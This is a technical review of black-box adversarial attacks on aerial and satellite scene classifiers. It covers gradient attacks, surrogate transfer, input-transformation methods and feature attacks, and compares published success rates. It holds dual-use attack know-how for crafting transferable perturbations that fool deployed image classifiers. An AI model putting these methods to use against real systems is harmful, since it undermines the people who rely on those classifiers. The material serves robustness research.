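# Black-box adversarial attacks on remote-sensing scene classifiers: surrogate transfer, generators and white-box comparisons

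## Scene classifiers and what an attacker can know

A scene classifier is a model that assigns one land-use or land-cover label, such as airport, forest or harbour, to a whole aerial or satellite image. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker constructs so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would still give it the original label. The victim model is the classifier the attacker wants to fool. A white-box attack uses the victim's architecture, weights and gradients, whereas a black-box attack works without them.

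Remote-sensing researchers began publishing on adversarial examples in 2018 and for some years worked mostly with white-box attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) turned to black-box attacks because, they argued, an outsider can rarely obtain the details of a deployed network. Much of the later work starts from the same premise but leaves open how much an outsider can learn by other means, such as sending the network images and reading its outputs.

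### The task and its datasets

Software can label an aerial image pixel by pixel, object by object, or as a whole. In *AID*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016) use "scene" for a local area, within a larger image, that has a clear meaning on the ground. They argue that sharper images made the pixel a poor unit of analysis. One pixel may cover a patch of roof or tarmac, which is not enough to tell a school from a shopping centre. A scene classifier instead works from the arrangement of the whole image.

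Nearly all current scene classifiers are neural networks. The network takes the pixel values of an image $x$, computes a score for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i(x)$ that sum to one. It predicts the class with the highest probability, $f(x)=\arg\max_i p_i(x)$. During training, a loss function $J(\theta,x,y)$ measures the error of the network with weights $\theta$ on an image whose true label is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $J=-\log p_y(x)$, which is near zero when the true class has a probability near one and grows as that probability falls.

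Large networks need more images than the older aerial datasets contain. Xia and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained from scratch on these datasets did worse than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of such photographs, remains common. For example, *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) uses ImageNet weights for both networks it tests on NWPU-RESISC45.

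That is one of the three public datasets on which most attack studies rely.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Image size in pixels | Ground width of one pixel | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 2,100 | 21 | 256 × 256 | about 0.3 m | US Geological Survey aerial images |
| AID | 10,000 | 30 | 600 × 600 | about 0.5 to 8 m | Google Earth |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 31,500 | 45 | 256 × 256 | about 0.2 to 30 m | Google Earth |

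UC Merced has 100 images per class, all from the United States. AID has 220 to 420 per class, from several countries, seasons and sensors. Cheng, Han and Lu (2017) introduced NWPU-RESISC45, with 700 images per class, in *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*. They argued that earlier datasets had too few classes and images and too little variation, and that accuracy on them had already saturated.

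Some classes in these datasets differ very little. UC Merced separates dense, medium-density and sparse residential areas mainly by how closely the buildings stand, and AID separates bare land from desert, and resorts from parks. An attack counts as a success whether it turns "dense residential" into "medium residential" or an airport into a forest. AID also came without a split between training and test images, as *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) notes, so researchers make their own. Xu and Ghamisi drew half of each dataset at random for training and attacked the rest, 1,050 images for UC Merced and 5,000 for AID. Two papers that both report on AID may therefore have trained different victim models and attacked different images.

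The sixteen networks that Xu and Ghamisi trained each correctly labelled between 90.28% and 97.90% of the unaltered test images from UC Merced, and between 88.30% and 96.30% of those from AID.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so that an image is a point $x\in[0,1]^d$. For a 256 × 256 colour image, $d$ is 196,608. The attacker adds a perturbation $r$ and submits $x+r$. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do:

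$$f(x+r)\neq y.$$

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label $\ell$ in advance and needs

$$f(x+r)=\ell .$$

On NWPU-RESISC45 an untargeted attacker has 44 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attacker has one, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

Nothing in these conditions stops the attacker from replacing the forest with a picture of an airport. The requirement that a person would still see a forest is hard to put into a formula, and researchers usually substitute a limit on the size of the change, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

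$$\|r\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the most common choice, $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. With $p=2$, size is Euclidean distance, which lets a few pixels change a lot if most change little. Neither measure models human vision. An opaque patch or a painted cloud exceeds any small budget of this kind, so attacks that use them need another argument that the image still looks right.

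The simplest measure of an attack's effect is the raw success rate. Xu and Ghamisi define it as

$$SR=\frac{n_{wrong}}{n_{total}},$$

the number of attacked test images that the victim mislabels, divided by the number of test images. It includes images that the victim had wrong before anyone touched them: their AlexNet, an early convolutional network, would score 9.72% on UC Merced with no attack at all.

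### The standard gradient attacks

The standard attacks hold a network's weights fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss, whereas training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)$, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Anyone who has the whole network can compute this gradient in one backward pass.

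**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x_{adv}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each component, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. The clip then brings any value outside the permitted range back into it. For small $r$ the loss is roughly linear, $J(x+r)\approx J(x)+r\cdot\nabla_x J$, and under the limit $\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon$ the term $r\cdot\nabla_x J$ is largest when every component moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. The predicted rise in the loss is then $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_1$, a sum over all 196,608 components, so changes too small to see can add up to a wrong label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label $\ell$ and subtracts the step,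 which lowers the loss for that label.

**I-FGSM and PGD.** The linear approximation holds only near $x$. The iterative version, I-FGSM (some papers call it BIM, the basic iterative method), recomputes the gradient after each of several smaller steps:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y))\big),\qquad x_0=x,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The steps could carry the image out of its budget. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, give two remedies: clip $x_t$ back to within $\epsilon$ of the original after each step, or set $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so that the total cannot exceed $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent, PGD, uses the same step followed by the clipping, which for $p=\infty$ is a projection onto the nearest permitted image. In common implementations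 it differs from I-FGSM mainly in starting from a random point inside the budget.

I-FGSM's extra steps make a large difference when the attacker has the victim model. Xu and Ghamisi (2022) attacked DenseNet121, a common convolutional network, on AID and measured a raw success rate of 55.04% for FGSM and 99.52% for I-FGSM with five steps. Some of that gain may come from a larger change to the image. They set both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ to 1, and the clip in their formula only keeps pixel values in range. If the formula is applied as written, five steps of size 1 can move a pixel five times as far as FGSM's single step.

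**The momentum variant.** MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sum:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

Dividing by the 1-norm (the sum of absolute values) puts the gradients from different steps on one scale. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. Directions that recur across steps build up in $g$, while those that keep flipping cancel. Xu and Ghamisi set $\mu=1$ and replace the sign with $g_{t+1}/\|g_{t+1}\|_\infty$. Under their rule, only the pixel value with the largest accumulated gradient moves by the full $\alpha$, and the others move in proportion.

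**Carlini–Wagner.** All the methods so far fix a budget and push the loss as high as it will go. The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually written C&W, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces an error:

$$\min_r \|r\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)\neq f(x).$$

An optimiser cannot easily handle a condition that is either met or not met, so the attack replaces it with a penalty and minimises $\|r\|_p+c\,g(x+r)$. In the untargeted form,

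$$g(x')=\max\Big(Z_y(x')-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i(x'),\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ before conversion to a probability. The penalty is positive while the true class leads, falls as a rival class catches up, and stops falling once the rival leads by $\kappa$. The weight $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a sure error. Xu and Ghamisi restate the attack more loosely, with the negative of the training loss as the penalty and the largest pixel change as the distance.

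Mei and colleagues observe that fixed-budget methods tend to cause errors more reliably and distance-minimising methods to leave less visible traces. The distinction also affects comparisons, because a distance-minimising attack has no budget unless the experimenter sets one.

### Levels of access

Every formula above needs the gradient of some network. What the attacker can do about the victim's gradient depends on the access available.

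| What the attacker has | What it allows | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights and gradients | Exact gradients of the victim's loss | White-box |
| The victim's output scores or probabilities | Estimated gradients, or a search guided by the scores | Black-box, query-based |
| The victim's output labels only | A search that learns only whether each image is mislabelled | Black-box, query-based |
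| No contact with the victim | An attack built on some other model, or on none | Black-box, query-free |

With output scores, an attacker can approximate the gradient numerically by raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two results. Doing this for every value in a 256 × 256 colour image takes 393,216 queries for one gradient. Practical methods use fewer queries. Xu and Ghamisi describe one, from Guo and colleagues, that picks a direction at random from a fixed set and tries adding it to the image or subtracting it. Other methods don't use the gradient at all. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cloud by a short list of numbers and adjusts the list by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, recombines them and retains the better ones.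 After each round, the attacker uses the victim's class probabilities to identify the most effective clouds.

Labels alone give an attacker much less information, because most small changes to an image don't change its label. HopSkipJumpAttack, a general computer-vision method in Mei and colleagues' list of black-box attacks, starts from an image that the victim model already mislabels. It then moves that image towards the original, staying close to the boundary where the label changes.

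An attacker with no access to the victim classifier has to work offline. The attacker usually uses a surrogate model, a classifier they have full access to, in place of the victim. They run a white-box attack on the surrogate and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the victim. The degree to which the examples do so is called their transferability.

Authors define these categories differently. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, call an attack black-box when the attacker must guess the classifier's details or estimate them through queries. Xu and Ghamisi apply the term to attackers with "no (or minimal) knowledge". Mei and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial access to the internals, and count both surrogate attacks and gradient estimation from queries as black-box. Under all of these definitions, a black-box attacker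 may see the victim's output scores, see only its labels, or have no contact with it, because in each case the attacker lacks the internals. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term whether an attack needs one submission to the victim or thousands. An attack is "query-free" only if the attacker builds the image without submitting anything to the victim or using its outputs.

A surrogate attack is not query-free if the attacker trained the surrogate to copy labels collected from the victim. A query-free attacker may still have the victim's training images and its list of classes. In experiments, researchers have to run the victim at the end to count its errors, which is harmless, but they sometimes also use that count to choose settings, which a query-free attacker in the field could not do. Xu and Ghamisi generated their adversarial images without queries, but they set a weight in their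 loss function after comparing success rates against Inception-v3, one of the victims in their results.

### Two meanings of "universal"

In the general literature on adversarial examples a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern $v$ that causes errors when added to many different images:

$$f(x+v)\neq f(x)\quad\text{for most images }x,\qquad \|v\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The attacker computes $v$ once and can then add it to images taken later. Mei and colleagues call such noise image-agnostic and report that it also transfers fairly well between networks.

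Xu and Ghamisi use "universal adversarial examples" to mean altered images that should each fool many networks, $f_1,f_2,\dots,f_m$, none of which was used to make them. They compute a separate perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is applied to many images and need only fool one network.

Their public collection, UAE-RS, contains one altered version of each test image from UC Merced and AID, all made with ResNet18, a small residual network, as the surrogate. All sixteen networks they tested in 2022 lost accuracy on these images. On the UC Merced part, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 2.95%, while RegNetX-8GF, a larger network of a different design, still labelled 40.76% of the images correctly. In practice, "universal" here means highly transferable, to a degree that varies between networks.

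### The first remote-sensing studies

Czaja and colleagues believed their study was the first of adversarial examples for satellite images in visible light. They had physical attacks in mind, in which someone lays material on the ground for the satellite to photograph, and simulated them digitally with an opaque square patch in the centre of the scene. They attacked a DenseNet-family network from the makers of Functional Map of the World, a dataset of repeated satellite views with 63 classes. The attack was targeted and white-box. One patch had to work across a whole sequence of at least eight views of the same place, taken at different times, and the classifier had labelled all the images correctly beforehand.

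A 30-metre-wide patch designed from one view made the classifier give 11.9% of the images the attacker's chosen label. A 50-metre-wide patch designed from four views raised that to 53.1%, and 67.3% of the images received some wrong label. These rates are low for attackers who knew everything about the classifier. Full access did not guarantee success because the patch covered only part of each image and had to work despite changes in season and light and imprecise alignment between views.

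Two studies from 2021 applied standard gradient attacks to scene classification without physical constraints. Chen and colleagues used FGSM and the basic iterative method against a range of classifiers for optical and radar images. According to Ma and colleagues, they found that attacked images tended to be misclassified into particular classes, a pattern they named attack selectivity. Xu, Du and Zhang tested targeted and untargeted FGSM. Both studies were mainly white-box, but Xu, Du and Zhang also tested examples built on one network against others. Examples built on AlexNet were very effective against AlexNet but mostly failed against ResNet and DenseNet models. Xu and Ghamisi reported a similar gap on the AID dataset a year later. Their FGSM examples built on AlexNet had a raw success rate of 88.74% against AlexNet and 11.92% against DenseNet201, which mislabels 3.70% of the same images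 when they are unaltered.

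## Transferring an attack from a surrogate model

Against a victim model that the attacker cannot contact, a surrogate attack has four steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate model that sorts images into the victim's classes or something close to them. Researchers usually train a public architecture on a public dataset.
2. Take a correctly labelled image and compute a perturbation with the surrogate's gradient in place of the victim's.
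3. Clip the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than the budget $\epsilon$, and save it as an ordinary image file.
4. Submit the finished image to the victim once.

The attack is query-free because the earlier steps use no information from the victim. Attacks of this kind are digital, which Mei and colleagues define as changing pixel values after the sensor has captured the scene, so the attacker also needs a way to get the altered file to the classifier.

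### Why a perturbation carries over

Two linear classifiers show why this can work. Suppose an image has only four pixel values and there are two classes. Each classifier multiplies the values by fixed weights and adds up the products. The sum is its margin, and the classifier gives the correct label while the margin is positive. The surrogate and the victim have the weights

$$w_s=(0.5,\,-0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1),\qquad w_v=(0.4,\,-0.1,\,-0.2,\,0.3).$$

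The gradient of a linear margin is the weight vector. An FGSM step of size 0.1 on the surrogate therefore lowers every value with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight.

| Pixel value | Change | Effect on surrogate's margin | Effect on victim's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
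| Total | | −0.11 | −0.06 |

An attacker who knew the victim's weights would instead step against the signs of those weights, and this white-box step would lower the victim's margin by 0.10. The transferred step lowers it by 0.06, or 60% as much. If both classifiers start with a margin of 0.05, the transferred step changes both labels. If both start at 0.08, it changes only the surrogate's label, although the white-box step would change the victim's.

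In general the victim's margin falls by

$$\epsilon\sum_i w_{v,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{s,i})=\epsilon\,(A-D),$$

where $A$ adds up the sizes of the victim's weights wherever the two classifiers agree in sign, and $D$ does the same wherever they disagree. Here $A$ is 0.8 and $D$ is 0.2. If the signs had nothing to do with each other, the two sums would roughly cancel and the perturbation would act like random noise. But the agreement needn't be strong. If all the victim's weights had the same size and 55% of the signs matched, a tenth of the white-box effect would survive, and over all the pixel values of a real image a tenth can be enough.

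In a neural network, the gradient at the current image replaces the fixed weights. Two networks trained to tell airports from harbours both have to respond to runways and water, so their gradients may point in similar directions. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, start from the hypothesis that perturbations aimed at such shared features transfer best. *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) similarly distinguishes semantic features, which different networks share, from features specific to one architecture. Perturbations that alter the architecture-specific features transfer less well from the surrogate to other models.

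### Overfitting to the surrogate

In the example, changing the third pixel value helps the attack against the surrogate but hurts it against the victim, and an attacker who has only the surrogate can't tell. Iterative attacks have more chances to make such changes, because each step follows the surrogate's gradient at the current image and the attack keeps raising the surrogate's loss even after the predicted label has changed. This fits Wang and colleagues' description of I-FGSM as better than FGSM against the model it runs on but poor at transfer.

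Attacks can succeed far less often on a victim model than on the surrogate used to create them. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for attacks on MTARSI, a set of 9,589 overhead images of 20 aircraft types. The experiments use only images that all the models labelled correctly beforehand, so each success rate is the share of these images that the victim mislabels after the attack. With a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, images created by running PGD on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fooled VGG-16 every time. The same images fooled ResNet-34, a residual network, 20.3% of the time and Inception-ResNet-v2, a deeper hybrid design, 8.4% of the time.

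Momentum is the remedy that adds the least computation, since it reuses gradients the attack has already computed. It damps directions that don't recur from step to step. In the same table, MI-FGSM with VGG-16 as the surrogate fooled ResNet-34 in 47.8% of cases and Inception-ResNet-v2 in 29.7%. It did no better than PGD against VGG-16 (99.9%), so momentum improved only transfer.

### Averaging over altered copies

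Most of the other remedies alter the image before each gradient calculation. The attacker makes $N$ randomly transformed copies of the current image, computes the surrogate's gradient through each one and averages:

$$\bar g_t=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_x J\big(\theta_s,T_k(x_t),y\big).$$

The averaged gradient then replaces the ordinary gradient in the momentum update. The attack uses the copies only to calculate the gradient, so the finished adversarial example is the original image plus a small perturbation, without any cutting or rotation.

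The linear case shows why this resembles having more surrogates. Rotating, resizing or rearranging an image is a linear operation on its pixel values, so it can be written as a matrix $T$, and

$$w_s\cdot(Tx)=(T^{\top}w_s)\cdot x .$$

Passing a transformed image through the surrogate is the same as passing the original image through a classifier with transformed weights. Twenty transformed copies therefore act as twenty related classifiers, and a perturbation that lowers all their margins depends less on the quirks of any one. Wang and colleagues give much the same reason for their method, noting that attacking several networks at once would be more direct but that an attacker often has only one.

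The methods differ mainly in the choice of $T$. Xie and colleagues' diverse input method (DIM) resizes the image to a random size and pads it back to a fixed one. The translation-invariant method averages gradients over copies of the image shifted in many directions, and approximates this average by blurring a single gradient. Another method uses several scaled copies of the image, and Admix adds a small portion of an image from a different class.

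Block shuffling and rotation (BSR), from Wang and colleagues, cuts the image into a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, shuffles them, and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees, filling any gaps with zeros. It averages over 20 such copies at every step. On 1,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim, BSR caused errors on 96.2% of images, compared with 82.2% for Admix and 64.4% for random resizing. All three used momentum and the same budget of 16.

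In the ablations, shuffling alone and rotation alone each transferred better than MI-FGSM, and combining them worked best. Rotating the whole image without cutting it gave the weakest transfer of the block settings tried. Using more than three blocks per side or angles beyond 24 degrees also reduced transfer, because the gradients then varied too much for the average to stabilize. Extra copies improved transfer up to about 20. Wang and colleagues gave the scaled-copies method only five copies per step, so some of BSR's lead over it may come from more averaging.

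Zhou (2025), in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, criticizes earlier transformations for leaving the content at a single position, and instead builds copies at several scales and positions.

### Rotation and flipping in overhead images

A transformed copy is useful only if its label still applies. If the surrogate no longer recognises an airport in the copy, its gradient gives the direction that worsens a mistake the transformation caused. Liu and colleagues point out that following this gradient pushes the perturbation in the wrong direction. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Inception-v3 still labelled about 86.8% of the shuffled and rotated photographs correctly.

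Overhead images should tolerate some of these changes better than ordinary photographs do, because gravity does not give them a top and a bottom. An ordinary photograph shows the sky above the ground, but a runway viewed from directly overhead can lie at any angle in the frame, depending on the site and on how the operator aligned the image. Rotating an airport image by a quarter-turn or mirroring it produces another plausible view of an airport. A classifier trained on many sites was probably trained on most orientations already. The tolerance has limits, since shadows keep a preferred direction within one region and season, and a network trained only on north-up images of a few places may depend on that direction.

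An attacker can therefore use flips and large rotations that would ruin an ordinary photograph. BSR's 24-degree rotation limit was tuned on ImageNet, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best limit for overhead images. Liu and colleagues ran competing methods at their recommended settings, so BSR may not have performed at its best in their tests on overhead images.

Rearranging the image is more doubtful. *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack* uses rotation and random occlusion because, it argues, the order of regions matters little in remote-sensing images. That is plausible for farmland or for UC Merced's residential classes, where the density of buildings looks much the same after the regions are rearranged, but less so for a bridge or a railway station, which a classifier may recognise by how the parts connect. Xia and colleagues justified scene classification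 by arguing that the arrangement of the whole image carries the meaning.

### Separating target from background

SFCoT, the first of the methods designed for overhead images, treats different parts of the image differently. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Remote Sensing Object Recognition via Spatial-Frequency Co-Transformation* (Fu, Liu and Lyu, 2024) proposed it for classifiers that name the type of an object, such as a ship or an aircraft. According to Liu and colleagues, the method is based on the observation that such classifiers depend mainly on the region around the target. SFCoT combines transformations of the image's pixel grid (its spatial representation) with transformations of its frequency representation, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness to fine detail. This separates the target from its background, and SFCoT then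 transforms the separated regions block by block before the gradient calculation.

Liu and colleagues' MTARSI table allows a comparison with the general methods. The figures are conditional success rates in per cent, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate. The last column averages over five victims, the three shown plus VGG-19 and DenseNet121.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Mean of five victims |
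|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.1 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 27.0 | 43.4 | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 44.9 | 68.4 | 33.8 | 52.2 |
| Admix | 49.4 | 64.3 | 31.3 | 52.0 |
| BSR | 68.7 | 88.8 | 35.8 | 69.1 |
| SFCoT | 77.2 | 91.6 | 32.4 | 72.5 |

BSR also works on blocks but doesn't separate target from background, so the gap between the last two rows shows roughly what the separation adds. It gives only a rough idea because the two methods differ in other ways too. The gap is 3.4 points here and about 12 with DenseNet121 as the surrogate. Liu and colleagues reran every method themselves on FGSCR-42, a set of 7,776 overhead images of 42 ship types. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, SFCoT averaged 80.1% and BSR 75.1%.

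The elaborate input transformations help little against Inception-ResNet-v2. Momentum alone reaches 31.2%, and the transformations add at most five points, compared with fifty on VGG-16. More varied copies of the input evidently don't remove the perturbations' dependence on the ResNet surrogate when the victim's design is this different.

SFCoT also assumes that the image contains a target to separate, such as a ship or an aircraft on an apron. But scene classifiers have to label forest, desert and dense housing, where the whole frame is the subject and the method's central step has much less to separate.

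### Local mixing, a logit loss and smoothing

In September 2025, Liu and colleagues combined a new input transformation with two changes to the loss. They also worked on object recognition, using the FGSCR-42 and MTARSI datasets.

The transformation, local mixing, starts from a batch of images that already carry the current perturbation. It applies a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation, a rescaling or a crop, to each image. It then copies the batch, shuffles the copy, and blends each image with its new partner inside one random rectangle. If $S_1[i]$ is the image, $S_2[i]$ its partner, and $R_i$ a mask equal to 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, the mixed image is

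$$\tilde x_i=R_i\odot\big(\eta S_1[i]+(1-\eta)S_2[i]\big)+(1-R_i)\odot S_1[i],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\eta$ is 0.5. Admix adds the foreign image everywhere. Local mixing leaves everything outside the rectangle alone, which should preserve more of what identifies the object. The attack averages gradients over 25 such rounds at each of 30 steps, or 750 gradients per image.

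For the loss, Liu and colleagues replace cross-entropy with $-z_y$, the negative of the network's raw score (its logit) for the true class. They argue that cross-entropy gradients fade as the iterations proceed. Written out, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla_x J=-(1-p_y)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i .$$

Both terms are close to zero when the network is almost certain of the true class, because $p_y$ is near 1 and every other $p_i$ is near 0. In an untargeted attack this happens at the start, and the gradient with respect to the scores grows as $p_y$ falls. The fading that Liu and colleagues describe therefore fits targeted attacks better, where the chosen label's probability climbs towards 1. Normalising the gradient and taking its sign also removes most of the effect of its overall size, but the size still matters inside the average over mixed copies. A copy that the surrogate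 labels with near certainty contributes almost nothing to that average under cross-entropy, but counts in full under the logit loss.

The other change favours smoother perturbations. Networks differ in their sensitivity to fine, rapidly alternating patterns, so a perturbation made of such patterns may work only on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues blur the perturbation with a small averaging filter, sum the absolute values of the result, and add this sum to the loss with a weight $\lambda$ of 200. They call the term a penalty on high frequencies, but in their formulas the attack raises the total loss, so the term rewards low frequencies instead. The effect is similar because neighbouring values with opposite signs cancel in the blur and add nothing to the loss, while those with the same sign add the most.

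In the ablation, the two parts of the loss help against different victim models. These are the conditional success rates on FGSCR-42 with DenseNet121 as the surrogate.

| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.00 | 88.17 | 98.66 | 99.58 | 59.45 |
| Logit loss | 96.16 | 96.25 | 99.41 | 99.83 | 60.53 |
| Logit loss with smoothing | 97.08 | 96.83 | 99.50 | 99.66 | 69.85 |

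The logit loss adds five to eight points against the VGG networks and one against Inception-ResNet-v2. Smoothing adds nine points against Inception-ResNet-v2 and less than one against any other victim. When Inception-ResNet-v2 is the surrogate instead, smoothing adds about seven points on average. The logit loss adds about one, though it does slightly worse against DenseNet121.

Smoothing therefore helps most against the victim that resisted the input transformations. A sweep over $\lambda$ on MTARSI, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, supports this. Success against Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 47% without smoothing to 75% at $\lambda=400$, while success against the other victims stayed above 90% up to $\lambda=200$ and then began to fall. Liu and colleagues chose 200 from these results, so they, like Xu and Ghamisi, tuned the attack on victims' errors. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial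 Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026) also works on frequency, making perturbations depend less on one particular mix of frequencies. It reports better transfer for several iterative attacks, often with larger gains against victims whose training included adversarial examples.

Mixing adds only modestly to the attack's success rate. On MTARSI with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the full attack fooled VGG-19 in 93.65% of cases and Inception-ResNet-v2 in 66.91%. With global mixing in the style of Admix, the figures were 90.03% and 57.89%. A version that Liu and colleagues describe as using no input transformation still reached 87.46% and 55.79%, well above SFCoT's 75.5% and 32.4%. Either the loss accounts for most of the advantage over SFCoT, or the two experiments differ in some other way.

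Liu and colleagues' main result is an average gain of 17.28% (in percentage points) on MTARSI with a ResNet surrogate. For each victim, they subtract the best competing method's success rate from their own, then average over the five victims and over ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. But they ran only their own attack on MTARSI and took the competitors' figures from the SFCoT paper, because the split into training and test images was the same. Unless both teams attacked identical trained weights, the two sets of success rates were measured on different victims. On FGSCR-42, where Liu and colleagues ran everything themselves, the same calculation for the two ResNets gives about 9.6 points. That is still a clear gain and the safer estimate, although it is smaller partly because success rates near 100% leave little room for improvement.

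The gain also requires more computing time. In Liu and colleagues' timing test on MTARSI, their attack took 2,130 seconds, compared with 399 for SFCoT and 214 for BSR. But time alone doesn't explain the gain, since Admix took 2,075 seconds and averaged only 52.0% over the five victims, compared with 90.4% for local mixing with the new loss.

### Learning which transformations to apply

All the methods above use a fixed set of transformations. *Transferability Reinforcement of Adversarial Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Fu, Bai et al., June 2026), by the SFCoT team and three further co-authors, drops that restriction and moves from object recognition to whole scenes. The team argues that remote-sensing images often lack a clear boundary between foreground and background, so different networks rely on quite different cues. On this argument, a fixed set of transformations can't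 imitate enough of that variety to prevent overfitting to the surrogate.

Hierarchical transformation composition treats the choice of transformations as a series of decisions. Small policy networks arranged in levels each choose an action, and their sequence of actions forms the transformation. The policy networks learn by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A separate value network predicts the reward. When the reward for a choice exceeds the prediction, the algorithm makes that choice more likely, but it limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

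The reward combines losses from the network's output with losses from its internal layers. Other attacks use internal losses directly in the gradient that changes the image. Fu and colleagues use them only to train the policy because, they argue, constraining the gradient directly weakens the attack. Updates to the image can then still be directed at causing an error, while the policy learns which transformations make that error transfer.

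Fu and colleagues tested the method on UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, two public scene-classification datasets of overhead images, and claim in their abstract that it achieves state-of-the-art transfer across various architectures. Because of the datasets used, this claim is more directly relevant to scene classifiers than the ship and aircraft results for SFCoT and local mixing.

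## Attacking the surrogate's internal features

Fu and colleagues keep losses from the network's internal layers out of the gradient that changes the image, but several earlier attacks on scene classifiers include them directly. A neural network processes an image in a sequence of layers, each of which outputs a stack of feature maps. A feature map, also called a channel, is a grid of numbers that record how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. The attacks described so far target the surrogate's final output. A feature attack targets an earlier layer, changing the image until the feature maps there no longer resemble those of the original. The attacker expects the later layers, in both the surrogate and the victim, to turn the altered features into a wrong label.

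### The argument for early layers

Yosinski and colleagues observed that different networks can form similar features in their shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. These layers respond to edges, changes of colour and fine texture, and they preserve much of the image's spatial detail. Deeper layers combine these patterns into more abstract features. Building on this observation, Xu and Ghamisi reason that networks with similar shallow features may also share weaknesses there, so an attack on those features should transfer better than an attack on the final scores.

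The way gradients are computed gives some support to this reasoning. The gradient of a final score passes back through every layer of the surrogate, so it depends on the peculiarities of each one. The gradient of a first-layer feature passes through little more than one convolution, which slides small filters across the image. If the victim has similar filters, a pixel change that alters the surrogate's first-layer features will alter the victim's in much the same way. The filters can be in a different order, because the attacker changes only the image. In the two-classifier example of the previous section, similar filters correspond to weights whose signs agree more often.

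A disturbance in the first layer causes a wrong label only if the victim's later layers pass it on. An edge filter responds to a quay, a runway and the side of a warehouse alike, so its output is weak evidence of the class. Deeper features are more closely tied to the label but differ more between networks. The best layer to attack is therefore a compromise, and theory alone doesn't determine which layer that is.

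The direct evidence that shallow features are similar is visual. Xu and Ghamisi show feature maps from the first pooling layer of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 and point to the resemblance, but they do not measure it. (A pooling layer shrinks the feature maps by summarising small neighbourhoods.) Some resemblance is expected between ResNet18 and DenseNet121, since both begin with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels followed by pooling.

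Xu and Ghamisi also cite Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, who found that attacks on intermediate layers were more powerful than attacks on the output scores. Those findings support attacking internal features in general, but not the first layer in particular. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the success rates of attacks built on the idea.

### Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack

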